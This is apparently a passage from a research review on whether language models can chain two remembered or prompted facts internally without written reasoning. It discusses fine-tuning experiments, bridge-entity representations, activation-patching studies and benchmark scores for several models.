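Balesni and colleagues had found an even sharper contrast between answering with and without written steps. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o families on invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models learned the facts and could chain them in writing, but they scored at chance when asked to answer immediately, even though the training had included 450 worked examples of the same kind of question about other people. Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document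 or were both in the prompt. It also answered about 20 percent of questions correctly when one fact was invented and the other was one it had learned before this training, such as who created a programming language.

Depth could explain part of this. A fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it, so a chain fails if the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Attention, however, can look up a fact from the prompt in any layer after the model has stored it. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help the model chain them.

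They suspect that models struggle to chain facts learned in training because they represent the linking name differently in each fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to output "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't require the model to represent the two alike. When both facts are in the prompt, "Hay" is an input from the start, which may be why attention can connect the facts.

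*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers some evidence that chaining two facts depends on how the model represents the bridge, the entity that links them. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 works whose authors the model knew. When the model had to complete "[title] was written by", the author was among the ten words that a late layer favoured most for 78 percent of the works. In "The person who wrote [title] died in", where the author is the bridge, the author almost never reached the top ten at the position where the bridge should be, in any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the activation there with the one that the model forms when it reads the author's name raised accuracy on such questions from 27 to 39 percent, so the model still got most of them wrong. The mismatch between the two activations also seems to differ from fact to fact, since a linear conversion fitted to half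 of the authors did not help with the other half.

For better-known facts, the bridge does appear in the model and affects the answer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automated method to 100 questions about capitals that go through an unnamed state or country, and found features for the missing place in 97 of them. Amplifying those features made the right answer more probable, and suppressing them made it less so. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that early layers resolve the first hop in such questions, middle layers pass the result to the last token, and later layers resolve the second hop. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that order, using chains of up to four facts.

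Newer models are better at chaining facts from memory, so these results don't establish a fixed limit. On one set of two-hop questions, answered without written reasoning, GPT-4 got about 10 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent. Gemini got 18 percent right at three hops. With filler after the question, in the form of a count from 1 to 300, its scores rose to 60 and 34 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can chain more facts. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the person Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra got it right every time, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got it right 30 percent of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70 percent of the time and Sol was never right.

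Astra is a looped transformer, meaning it runs activations through some of its layers more than once. Looping would give it another opportunity to use a fact stored in an early layer, which might explain the improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. The questions also test facts learned in training rather than facts given in the prompt, so the results make it likely, but don't show directly, that Astra can chain facts from a prompt at least as well as Kimi can.

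### The experiment that is missing

Near-perfect scores with 16 decoy chains are hard to explain without some form of chaining, but they don't show whether the model ever represents the bridge entity separately and uses it for the second lookup. Researchers can test this by replacing the bridge entity's representation. *CaKE* (2025) describes the procedure for facts stored in the weights. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the experimenter replaces the model's representation of France with that of China. If the model uses the bridge entity for the second lookup, it should then answer "renminbi".

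A version of this experiment for facts in a prompt would replace "Bob" with "Dan" in the query state for the question about Alice's brother, at whichever middle layers seem to contain "Bob". If the model first finds the brother and then looks up the fact about him, it should now answer "Peru". If it merged the two facts while reading the prompt, it can answer without representing Bob in the query state, so the replacement should not change the answer. No published work appears to have tried this in a large pretrained model with both facts in the prompt.

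*A Implies B* (2024) comes closest to testing this. Its prompts state rules and facts, such as "A or B implies C", "A is true" and "B is false", and ask for the truth value of C. The model then writes a short proof. Before writing the first word, it has to find the rule about C and use it to find the relevant facts. The researchers studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which got 70 to 86 percent of the proofs right on the versions of the task they were given.

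They changed the variable in the question, copied activations between the two runs, and found four groups of attention heads that matter. In Gemma-2-9B, the first group finds the rule that the question is about. The second moves the result to the last token, the third attends to the facts, and the fourth selects the first word of the proof. Most of this happens only after the model has processed the question, as in Guo and colleagues' network.

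This is good evidence that pretrained models can make one lookup depend on another when both pieces of information are in the prompt. But it doesn't supply the missing test. The first word of the proof is "A", one of the variables that link the question to the facts, so the model writes the bridge down, whereas a two-hop question would require it to go on to something else without doing so. The edits also changed the question, the order of the rules or the truth values, but never the bridge alone. Small networks may not be a reliable way to fill this gap. In the same paper, three-layer transformers trained on these puzzles solved them almost perfectly, but they blended the steps together in a way the large models did not.

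In Feng and Steinhardt's test about the colour that Elizabeth likes, swapping the countries' tags showed that an edit to one stored fact can carry through a chain in a large model. But the edit changed the start of the chain, and it would have had the same effect whether the model made the lookups one after another or had already attached the colour to Elizabeth.
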